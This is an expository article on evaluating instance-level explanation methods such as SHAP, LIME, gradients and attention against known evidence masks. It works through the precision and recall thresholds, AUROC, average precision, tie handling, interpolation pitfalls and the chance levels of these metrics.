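# Scoring explanations of single predictions against known evidence with AUROC and average precision

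## Importance scores, known evidence and the problem of the cut-off

Many methods for explaining a machine-learning model work on one prediction at a time. They divide the input into elements, such as the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the atoms of a molecule, and give each element an importance score, a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. When they know which elements should matter, they can test the scores directly against an evidence mask, which marks each element as evidence (1) or not (0). The scores run along a scale, but the mask has only two values. One way to compare them is to pick a cut-off and count every element that scores above it as important. Two metrics, AUROC and average precision, avoid the cut-off by grading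 the whole ranking of elements.

### A worked example

In *ferret*, a paper on a software library for comparing explanation methods, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The classifier gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.92. The sentence's elements are tokens, which are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks that a language model reads as units. The table shows the scores that three methods gave the tokens for the "positive" label. The last column is an evidence mask, invented for illustration, which marks both uses of "great" and the word "nap", which turns the second "great" into a joke.

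| Token | SHAP | Gradient | LIME | Evidence mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 1 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 | −0.24 | 1 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 |

SHAP estimates what a token adds to the prediction, on average, when it joins different combinations of the other tokens. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's numerical representation. LIME, a perturbation method, alters the input many times, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights become the scores. Attention weights, which many neural networks use to weight the elements they combine, are another common source of scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*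 (Sun, 2026) surveys these families of methods, all of which produce one number per token.

The three methods disagree badly. SHAP ranks the second "great" joint first, while LIME ranks it last, with a negative score, which means the word pulled the prediction away from "positive".

### Two meanings of "instance-level"

Papers often call an explanation of this kind "instance-level", because it concerns one input, or instance, rather than the model's general behaviour. The term has another meaning in multiple instance learning, where a model receives a bag, a set of items with one label for the whole set, and the instances are the items in the bag. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) describes key instances as those that trigger the bag's label, and uses attention weights to find them. In digital pathology, a typical application, software cuts a tumour slide into patches,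 and only the whole slide has a diagnosis. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) use such slides and also artificial bags of handwritten digits, where they know which digits support the label and which count against it.

The grading task is the same in both senses. *Multiple Instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2024) shows a bag of five handwritten sevens next to a query, which is another handwritten seven. The model has to predict whether the writer of the query also wrote any of the five. That writer wrote the third and fourth, so the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. One model's attention scores were 0.209, 0.223, 0.200, 0.290 and 0.078. As with the seven tokens, there is one score and one mask value per item, and the grade measures how well the scores pick out the items marked 1. The two senses can also coincide. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*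 (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) treats a single image as a bag of overlapping patches, so explaining one prediction means scoring the items in a bag.

### What the mask stands for

An explanation scores better against the mask for the film review if it ranks "nap" highly, and SHAP gave "nap" a score of zero. The classifier called a sarcastic review positive with great confidence, so it may well have made no use of the word. Attanasio and colleagues agree, and think "great" pushes this model towards "positive" whatever the context. In their deletion tests, removing the tokens that SHAP scored highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.41, averaged over removals of different sizes, compared with 0.34 for the gradient scores and 0.01 for LIME. One sentence proves little, but on this evidence SHAP's zero describes the model correctly, and SHAP scores lower against the mask because of it.

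Researchers call an explanation plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people regard as the evidence, and faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model used. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support each label. They point out that agreement with those passages indicates plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on them.

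People's marks can also leave out a cue that a model uses for good reason. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) discusses the opening "A report about the Impressionists", after which the verb has to be "has", not "have". Under the standard test, "report" should get the highest score because it is the singular subject. But the article "A" also shows that the noun is singular. A model that uses "A" gets the right verb for a good reason, but its explanation still looks implausible.

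According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), rival conceptions of faithfulness differ over which kinds of facts about a model an explanation must match.

Evidence masks come from three sources, and the source determines which of the two properties a good result supports. The most familiar source is annotators, whose masks test plausibility.

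Researchers can also build data with the evidence planted in it. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists several ways to do this: insert a trigger that changes the prediction, assemble a mosaic in which one region holds the reason for the label, or compute the label from the input with a noise-free formula. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses planted evidence for time series, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses it for images and tables as well. Scoring against planted evidence comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but only under the assumption, stated by DFKI, that a model that predicts accurately must have used the intended evidence. This assumption can fail if the data contain another way to reach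 the right label. To make it safer, some researchers score only explanations of correct predictions. This rule, which Mihaila (2026) follows in *Learning to Explain*, would exclude the film review if its correct label is "negative".

The third source is a model built to follow a known rule. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanation methods on networks constructed to recognise particular patterns in molecules. This is the most direct test of faithfulness of the three, because nobody has to guess which rule the network uses. A method that does well on it may still do badly on a network that learned its rule from data.

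### Two cut-offs, two verdicts

Suppose that everyone accepts the mask. Grading then means treating the explanation as a classifier of elements, as Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, do for items in a bag. Choose a threshold and declare every element important whose score reaches it. The evidence elements among those are the true positives (TP), and the others are the false positives (FP). Three ratios summarise the outcome:

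- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the selected elements that are evidence.
- Recall = TP / (number of evidence elements), the share of the evidence that the explanation found. The true positive rate is another name for the same quantity.
- False positive rate = FP / (number of elements that are not evidence), the share of the irrelevant elements that the explanation selected by mistake.

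The review has three evidence tokens and four others. At thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1, SHAP and the gradient method come out as follows.

| Threshold | Method | Selected tokens | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | SHAP | Great, great | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | Gradient | nap | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | SHAP | Great, movie, great | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
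| 0.1 | Gradient | Great, movie, great, nap | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.2, SHAP gives the better explanation because it finds twice as much of the evidence as the gradient method and makes no more mistakes. At 0.1, the gradient method has higher precision and recall, even though the importance scores are the same. Many papers combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which also favors SHAP at 0.2 (0.80 to 0.50) and the gradient method at 0.1 (0.86 to 0.67). A third rule takes each method's three highest-scoring tokens, because the mask has three ones. Under this rule the methods tie, since both find two of the three evidence tokens and wrongly include "movie".

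### Why a cut-off is hard to justify

Importance scores are not calibrated probabilities, so they have no natural cut-off. A SHAP score of 0.35 does not mean a 35% chance that the token matters. If the scores were calibrated, seven in ten elements with a score of 0.7 would be evidence, and 0.5 would separate the likely from the unlikely, but no score in the example reaches 0.5. Haab and colleagues likewise point out that we cannot expect attention scores to be calibrated, so metrics that first turn them into yes-or-no decisions, such as accuracy and F1, need care.

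The scale also depends on the method. LIME's highest score for the review is 0.17, so a threshold of 0.2 selects no tokens and precision becomes zero divided by zero. In the comparison by Attanasio and colleagues, a variant of integrated gradients gave all seven tokens negative scores. Because scores can be negative, the evaluator must also choose whether to rank tokens by signed score or by absolute size. LIME's top three tokens by signed score are "nap", the exclamation mark and "for", and only one of them is evidence. Its top three by absolute size are "great", "nap" and "movie", and two of them are evidence.

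Rescaling every method's scores to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem of the cut-off. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) found this with seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using outlines of the lesions as masks. The measure was intersection over union, the overlap between the selected region and the outline divided by the area that the two cover together. LIME came fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own result was 0.157 each time. The other methods' results fell as the threshold rose, in one case from 0.198 to 0.054, because fewer of their pixels kept high values after rescaling. LIME's rise in rank therefore reflects how the other methods' scores were distributed, and there is no reason to think that it located lesions better at 0.7 than at 0.3.

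Even within one method, a threshold that suits one input may not suit the next. Choe and colleagues examined this in object localisation, where a model learns from image labels alone and its score map has to show where the object is. They report that score statistics differ vastly between images and that the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network. Earlier papers had fixed the threshold, usually at 0.2, or tuned it, in one case by looking at a few results. Published accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs had climbed from 49.4% to 62.3%. When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same amount of tuning data and its own best threshold, the five newer methods showed no major improvement over the baseline. Much of the apparent progress disappeared in this fair comparison, although part of that progress is explained by unequal tuning data rather than by the threshold.

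A common compromise is to select a fixed number of elements instead of using a fixed score. DeYoung and colleagues take the top *k* tokens when they need a yes-or-no selection for their deletion tests, with *k* set to the average length of the passages that annotators marked in each dataset. The scale of the scores then has no effect, because only their order matters. But every input in a dataset gets the same selection length, regardless of how much evidence it contains, and DeYoung and colleagues concede that they have to pick a particular *k*. Mihaila's choices range from 3 tokens for film reviews to 9 for hateful posts and 15 for a grammar dataset.

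Mihaila's comparison also shows how using different cut-off rules can make methods hard to compare. Mihaila cuts the scores of the proposed method, a small network trained on annotators' marks, at 0.5, but applies the top-*k* rule to the established methods. On the hateful posts, the network reaches an F1 of 0.473 and the best established method 0.396. Some of that gap may come from better scores and some from the different rule, and F1 cannot separate the two, so Mihaila also reports AUROC.

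Outside the laboratory there is no mask, so a user can't tell which threshold would work best. Xu and colleagues don't choose one, because they want to avoid disputes over how to set thresholds. They also note that attention scores, which must sum to 1 within a bag, would probably need a different threshold for each bag size. Instead, they use AUROC and average precision, which summarise the results at every possible threshold and depend only on how the scores rank the elements. For example, squaring all of SHAP's scores for the film review would lower its two highest from 0.35 to about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.2 would select nothing, but the order of the tokens and both metrics would stay the same.

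## What AUROC and average precision compute

AUROC and average precision (AP) are both computed by lowering a threshold from above the highest importance score, where no element counts as important, until every element does. Each time the threshold reaches a new score, the elements with that score also count as important, and precision, recall and the false positive rate change. Each metric summarizes these changes in one number between 0 and 1.

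### Lowering the threshold through a bag of five

The bag of five handwritten sevens from Xu and colleagues, with its mask of 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, is small enough to work through by hand. The attention scores in the previous section came from GABMIL, a model that uses gated attention. As the threshold falls, the items enter the selection in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, 5.

| Threshold | Item that enters | Evidence? | TP | FP | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
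|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.290 | 4 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.223 | 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.209 | 1 | no | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.200 | 3 | yes | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.078 | 5 | no | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each row gives one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, and one point on the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a fixed set of elements, every point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. The two metrics therefore use almost the same information but add it up differently.

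### AUROC counts pairs

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. The curve rises when an evidence item enters the selection and moves right when any other item enters. GABMIL's curve rises to 0.5 for item 4, moves right for items 2 and 1, rises to 1 for item 3 and moves right again for item 5. Each move to the right adds a strip to the area. The bag has three non-evidence items, so each strip is one third wide. A strip's height is the share of the evidence that entered earlier, which is the share that scores higher than the item entering. The heights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the area is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.667.

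Adding up the strips amounts to counting pairs. Take every possible pair of one evidence element and one other element, and check which of them has the higher score. For an input with *n* elements, of which *m* are evidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the evidence element scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (*m* × (*n* − *m*))

The bag has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one evidence item and one non-evidence item. Item 4 outscores all three non-evidence items and item 3 outscores only item 5, so four of the six pairs are correct, which again gives 0.667. Statisticians call this the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen evidence item outscores a randomly chosen non-evidence item, with ties counted as half.

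A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a completely reversed one has 0, and random rankings average 0.5. The documentation for *roc_auc_score* in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, also gives a rescaled version, 2 × AUROC − 1, for which random guessing averages 0. This equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For GABMIL it is 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.333.

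### Average precision looks only where evidence enters

The formula for AP, as the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* states it, is:

AP = Σ (R*ₙ* − R*ₙ*₋₁) × P*ₙ*

Here R*ₙ* and P*ₙ* are recall and precision at the *n*th threshold, counting down from the highest score, and recall starts at zero. Recall rises only when evidence enters the selection, so in GABMIL's table the rows for items 2, 1 and 5 add nothing to AP. The other two rows each add 0.5 to recall, at precisions of 1 and 0.5, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

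If no scores are tied, each evidence element adds the same amount to recall, so AP is the plain average of the precision at each evidence element's rank. Item 4 ranks first, where precision is 1/1, and item 3 ranks fourth, where precision is 2/4.

An irrelevant element lowers AP if it ranks above any evidence element, because it lowers the precision at which that evidence is selected. An irrelevant element ranked below all the evidence affects neither AP nor AUROC. For example, CAP-VEMA and CAP-DBA, two models that Xu and colleagues designed, both rank items 4 and 3 first and score 1 on both metrics, although they order the remaining items differently.

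### Why two models with the same AUROC differ in average precision

PMA, a model that pools the items with several attention heads, gave the five items in the same bag scores of 0.491, 0.014, 0.442, 0.034 and 0.019, which puts them in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2. From highest score to lowest, the mask values are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 for PMA and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 for GABMIL. PMA also gets four of the six pairs right, so its AUROC is the same, 0.667. But its AP is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.583, compared with GABMIL's 0.75.

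The reason is easier to see with both metrics written as penalties. When no scores are tied:

- AUROC = 1 − the average, over evidence elements, of (irrelevant elements ranked above it / all irrelevant elements).
- AP = 1 − the average, over evidence elements, of (irrelevant elements ranked above it / its own place in the ranking).

GABMIL ranks no irrelevant items above item 4 and two above item 3, while PMA ranks one above each. Both models therefore make two errors. AUROC divides every error by three, so the models get the same score. AP divides each error by the rank of the evidence item involved. GABMIL's two errors both involve the item in fourth place, so they add up to 2/4 before averaging. PMA's errors involve the items in second and third place, so they add up to 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83.

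*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) derives a general version of this result for AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP estimates. Maximising either metric means keeping the false positive rate low at the scores of the evidence elements. AUROC weights the false positive rates at these scores equally, while AUPRC weights each one by the inverse of the "firing rate", the share of all elements that score higher. The weight is therefore largest near the top of the ranking, where that share is small.

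The same paper also shows that correcting any single ranking mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, while the gain in AUPRC depends on how high in the ranking the mistake is. In the bag of five, one swap of neighbouring items would turn each model's ranking into one with mask values 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, for which both metrics equal 0.833. The swap is between third and fourth place for GABMIL, and between first and second for PMA. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.167, but GABMIL's raises AP by 0.083 and PMA's by 0.25.

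With more elements, the two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top, and the high precision there accounts for most of its AUPRC. Such reversals are possible only when the ROC curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one method's ROC curve is never below the other's, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either.

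Whether errors at the top of the ranking deserve extra weight depends on how people will use the explanation. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* recommends favouring improvements at the top when false positives do more harm, and improvements at lower scores when missed positives do. Someone who reads only the three highlighted words in a review is in the first case, so AP suits them. A pathologist who has to find every diseased patch on a slide is closer to the second. AUROC is the better of the two metrics there, although it gives all mistakes equal weight and so doesn't favour low-ranked evidence.

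The choice between AUROC and AP matters for the film review from the previous section, where SHAP and the gradient method tied when each could select three tokens. AUROC is 0.67 for SHAP and 0.83 for the gradient method, while AP is almost the same for both, at 0.810 and 0.806. SHAP ranks both uses of "great" first but puts "nap" last, below four irrelevant tokens, so it orders four of the twelve pairs of relevant and irrelevant tokens incorrectly. The gradient method gets only two pairs wrong, because it ranks "movie" second, above both uses of "great". AP gives less weight to errors near the bottom of the list, so it penalizes SHAP less than AUROC does. Neither metric requires the evaluator to choose a threshold, but the evaluator still has to decide which errors matter most.

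### Only the order counts

Both metrics depend on the scores only through the order in which elements enter the selection. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores of an input keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal. The thresholds change, but the elements enter in the same order, so every row of the table keeps its counts, and AUROC and AP stay the same. Such functions include adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number, rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the softmax function, which turns a model's raw attention values for a bag into positive weights that sum to 1.

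AUROC and average precision do not depend on a threshold, so they are unaffected by the differences in scale that caused problems for the fixed cut-offs in the previous section.

The guarantee covers only changes that preserve the order of the scores, and some routine processing steps change it. Taking absolute values is the most drastic. On the film review, LIME has an AUROC of 0.42 and an AP of 0.61 when items are ranked by signed score, the worst of the three methods. It gets 0.92 on both, the best of the three, when they are ranked by absolute value. Rounding, or setting all negative scores to zero, creates ties between scores that differed. Combining several sets of scores can also change the order. Xu and colleagues average the attention scores over all of a model's heads before ranking the items, and combining them differently could produce a different ranking.

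The guarantee also applies to one input at a time. If an evaluator pools the elements of many inputs into one long ranking, rescaling each input separately can change the result.

### Tied scores

Ties are common in explanations because some methods give many elements a score of exactly zero. For example, Xu and colleagues include a baseline that puts all its weight on the item most similar to the query. Its scores for the bag of five are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. As the threshold falls, item 4, which is evidence, enters first, and the other four items then enter together.

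AUROC handles ties by giving each tied pair half credit. Item 4 scores higher in all three of its pairs and item 3 ties in all three of its pairs, so AUROC is (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.75. Breaking the ties at random would give the same result on average.

The precision-recall curve is harder because it has a gap. The baseline's curve has one point at recall 0.5 and precision 1, where only item 4 is selected, and another at recall 1 and precision 0.4, where all five items are selected. No threshold gives a point between them. AP fills the gap with a step, applying the lower precision to all of the added recall, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. Some software instead joins the two points with a straight line, which makes the mean precision over the gap 0.7 and the area 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

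Points on the ROC curve can be joined by straight lines because, as Davis and Goadrich explain, an evaluator could reach any point between two thresholds by tossing a weighted coin to decide which one to apply. But precision doesn't change in a straight line as recall rises. Suppose the evaluator selected item 4 and a random half of the four tied items. The selection would contain 1.5 evidence items and 1.5 others on average, giving a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.5. A straight line would put precision at 0.7 at that recall. The area under the curve that follows these average counts is 0.78.

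Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can overstate the area under it, and the error grows when evidence is rare. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 433 positive cases and 56,164 negative ones, a classifier finds 2% of the positives without a mistake and has no useful ranking for the rest. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

An explanation that gives every element the same score is the extreme case. It contains no information about where the evidence is. There is only one threshold, at which all the elements enter together. Recall goes from 0 to 1 in one step, and precision equals *m*/*n*, the evidence share. AP is therefore 1 × evidence share. For the straight-line area, the curve also needs a starting point. In scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the developers add one at recall 0 and precision 1,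 so that the graph starts on the vertical axis. The starting point doesn't affect AP, because no recall is gained there. A straight line from it to the only real point, however, encloses a trapezoid of width 1 with sides of 1 and the evidence share, so the area is:

(1 + evidence share) / 2

If 5% of the elements are evidence, the uninformative explanation scores 0.05 when the area is calculated with steps and 0.525 when it is calculated with straight lines. The table compares the two calculations for the bag of five.

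| Scores | AUROC | AP (steps) | Straight-line area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABMIL | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| PMA | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Baseline | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| All scores equal | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.700 |

When the area is computed with straight lines, the uninformative explanation scores well above PMA and almost as high as GABMIL, and the baseline moves ahead of GABMIL. For GABMIL and PMA, which have no ties, the straight-line area is lower than AP. The distortion therefore favours methods that produce many ties over methods that rank every element.

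Dingwall's *Stepping away from linear interpolation* used this argument to propose the step method for scikit-learn, which at the time drew straight lines. One demonstration rounded a model's scores for 5,000 cases, 5% of them positive, to the nearest tenth. Rounding discards information, so the area should fall. It did fall with steps, but it rose with straight lines.

Dingwall also defends the step as the result of adding a little random noise to tied scores to break the ties. This defense holds for thousands of elements but not for five. Ordering the baseline's four tied items at random gives an average AP of 0.82, well above the step method's 0.70. In short inputs, AP therefore penalizes ties, and a method can get a higher AP from meaningless differences in the last decimal place of its scores.

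### One classifier, six results

Scikit-learn has used steps since version 0.19, but other software follows different conventions. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools used, by their estimate, in more than 3,000 published studies. They applied all ten to one classifier of immune cells and got six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier resembled the baseline model in the bag of five because almost everything was tied. It gave one score to a single cluster of cells and another to all the rest. The AP method generally produced the lowest values and straight lines the highest. Most of the tools gave the same AUROC.

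The disagreements also changed which classifier won. In a contest among 13 teams to predict a complication of pregnancy, the same team came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings.

Some of the faults that Chen and colleagues found would cause particular problems when scoring explanations. One tool orders tied elements as they appear in the input. Under that rule, the baseline's AP for the bag of five would be 0.75, but it would be 1 if item 3 came first in the bag. For a sentence, an explanation's AP could depend on whether the evidence came early or late. Several tools always start the curve at precision 1, even if the highest-scoring element is wrong, as it is for PMA. Drawing a straight line from there to PMA's first point with nonzero recall raises the area under PMA's curve from 0.417 to 0.667.

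Chen and colleagues advise against joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines, and ask researchers to name the tool, its version and the method it uses to join the points. Where feasible, they also recommend reporting results from two sound methods, such as AP and the curve based on average counts. Studies of explanations join the points in different ways. Xu and colleagues used scikit-learn 1.2.0, and their baseline result of 0.7 confirms that they computed AP by steps. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* uses every distinct score as a threshold, as AP does, but computes the area with straight lines, so its results are not directly comparable with AP values from other papers.

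### When a metric has no value

AUROC needs at least one evidence element and at least one other element. Without both, there are no pairs to count, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. AP needs at least one evidence element, because recall is a share of the evidence. If every element is evidence, as in a one-word review whose only token is evidence, AP is defined but useless, because precision is 1 at every threshold and every explanation gets a perfect score.

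Masks that contain only ones or only zeros can distort an average over a dataset, because software handles the two metrics differently. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* release notes, the AUROC function now returns "not a number" and a warning for such masks. The AP function also issues a warning when a mask contains no evidence, but it sets recall to 1 at every threshold and returns 0, which looks like an ordinary score.

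Suppose that 20 of 100 inputs contain no evidence and that a method ranks the other 80 perfectly. AUROC is undefined for the 20 inputs, so an evaluator who skips them gets an average AUROC of 1.00. The average AP is only 0.80, because it includes a zero for each of those inputs, whatever the explanation. Inputs that consist entirely of evidence inflate the average AP, because every method gets a perfect score on them, which also makes good and bad methods look more alike.

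The remedy is to remove such inputs before computing either metric and to report how many there were. Xu and colleagues score only bags with a positive label, which by definition contain at least one key instance, so every mask contains some evidence. This rule prevents false zeros in AP, but a small bag in which every item is a key instance still gets a perfect AP automatically.

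## How input length and the share of evidence move the scores

The chance level of a metric is its expected value when the elements are ranked at random. For AUROC it is 0.5 for every input, because a random ranking places the evidence element ahead in half of the pairs on average. For AP it depends on the number of elements and how many of them are evidence.

### Chance level of average precision

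The evidence share only approximates the chance level of AP, although many researchers treat the two as equal. Bestgen (2015) showed this in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* with the example of a search that returns five documents, two of them relevant. These are the same counts as in the bag of five handwritten sevens. The relevant documents can occupy ten pairs of positions. The AP of these ten rankings ranges from 0.33 to 1 and averages 0.593, far above the evidence share of 0.4.

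The average is higher because the precision at each evidence element's rank includes that element. If an evidence element ranks first by luck, the precision at that rank is 1, even if it is the only evidence among a thousand elements.

Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already found a closed expression for the chance level. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, prove a more general formula, for an AP that looks only at the top *k* ranks. When *k* covers the whole list of *n* elements, *m* of them evidence, the argument has four steps:

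1. The element at rank *i* is evidence with probability *m*/*n*.
2. If it is, the other *m* − 1 evidence elements lie at random among the remaining *n* − 1 ranks. On average, (*i* − 1)(*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of them rank higher.
3. The expected precision at that rank is therefore [1 + (*i* − 1)(*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1)] / *i*.
4. Multiplying by *m*/*n*, adding up over all ranks and dividing by *m* gives the expected AP.

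The result is:

Chance AP = (1/*n*) × [*Hₙ* + (*m* − 1)(*n* − *Hₙ*)/(*n* − 1)]

where *Hₙ* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. For the bag of five, *Hₙ* is 2.283 and chance AP is 0.5925. The same formula can be rearranged to show how far the evidence share is off:

Chance AP = evidence share + (1 − evidence share) × (*Hₙ* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

The last factor depends only on the length of the input. It is 0.32 for 5 elements, 0.03 for 150 and just under 0.01 for 600, which is why Bestgen found the evidence share accurate to within 0.01 for 600 or more documents. Sentences and bags usually have far fewer than 600 elements.

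| Elements | Evidence elements | Evidence share | Chance AP | Chance AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.593 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.127 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.5 |

An AP of 0.3 is worse than guessing when three of the ten words in a sentence are evidence, but more than twice the chance level when three of the fifty words in a paragraph are.

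An explanation can score above chance on one metric and below chance on the other. On the bag of five, PMA's AUROC of 0.667 is above the chance level of 0.5, but its AP of 0.583 is slightly below the chance level of 0.5925. On the film review, where chance AP is 0.58, LIME's signed scores are slightly above chance on AP (0.61) but below it on AUROC (0.42). LIME ranks "nap" first, which raises AP a lot, but it ranks the two uses of "great" fifth and last.

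### High AUROC with a poor top of the list

Chance levels describe useless explanations, but the evidence share also affects the scores of good ones. Suppose that a threshold selects 80% of the evidence and 10% of everything else. On an input of 1,000 elements with 300 evidence elements, it selects 240 correctly and 70 wrongly, so precision is 0.77. If only 10 elements are evidence, it selects 8 correctly and 99 wrongly, and precision is 0.07. In general:

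Precision = TPR × share / [TPR × share + FPR × (1 − share)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives this relationship from Bayes' rule. Both rates are fractions within one class, so neither depends on how large the other class is. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) illustrates the point by deleting a random half of the positive cases, which leaves recall and the false positive rate where they were but lowers precision.

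AUROC uses only these two rates, so it can be high on a long input even if the highest-ranked elements are all irrelevant. For example, suppose an input has 1,000 elements, 10 of them evidence, and an explanation ranks 50 irrelevant elements first, then all the evidence, then the rest. Each evidence element outscores 940 of the 990 irrelevant ones, so AUROC is 0.95, but a user who checked the top 50 elements would find no evidence. AP is 0.10, which is low but about six times the chance level of 0.016. The high AUROC reflects that the explanation has narrowed the search from 1,000 elements to 60.

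The same thing happens with real data. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) tested five tools on 111 genes for microRNAs (small regulatory molecules) and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772.

### The dispute over sparse evidence

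Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that precision-recall curves suit imbalanced data better than ROC curves. In their simulations, one classifier found half of 1,000 positive cases and produced 160 false positives among 1,000 negative cases. With 10,000 negative cases, it produced 1,600 false positives. Precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve stayed the same. They also simulated two classifiers that had the same AUROC of 0.8 but different AUPRCs, because one placed far more positive cases at the very top of its ranking.

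Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, ran similar simulations with positive shares of 1%, 10% and 50% and saw the same pattern, but they interpret it differently. They argue that AUROC is stable because the classifier's ability to separate the classes has not changed, and that a curve that moves with the class ratio partly describes the dataset. The ROC curve also doesn't hide poor precision, since anyone who knows the class ratio can calculate precision from a point on the curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise concludes that AUPRC is lower because it measures something different, not because AUROC is an overestimate.

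Papers often claim, without adequate support, that AUPRC is the better metric for imbalanced data. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* found this claim in 424 papers, of which 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. Papers most often miscited Davis and Goadrich, who wrote about the curves but never recommended one area under the curve over the other.

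Much of this dispute doesn't apply to grading explanations if every method explains the same inputs. The evidence share is then the same for all of them, so it can't by itself make one metric fairer than the other. The choice then depends on which errors matter, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* recommends AUROC for comparisons with no particular use in mind. The evidence share matters again when comparing results between datasets, and Richardson and colleagues have the better argument in that case.

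*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, still recommends AUPRC on imbalanced test sets. Its rankings of methods by AUROC and AUPRC were less similar when negative cases outnumbered positive ones ten to one. This shows that the choice of metric matters, but not which metric is right. The two rankings are often similar except at the top. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared the metrics on 48 biomedical datasets and found a median rank correlation of 0.926, but the top-ranked method differed on 19 of them.

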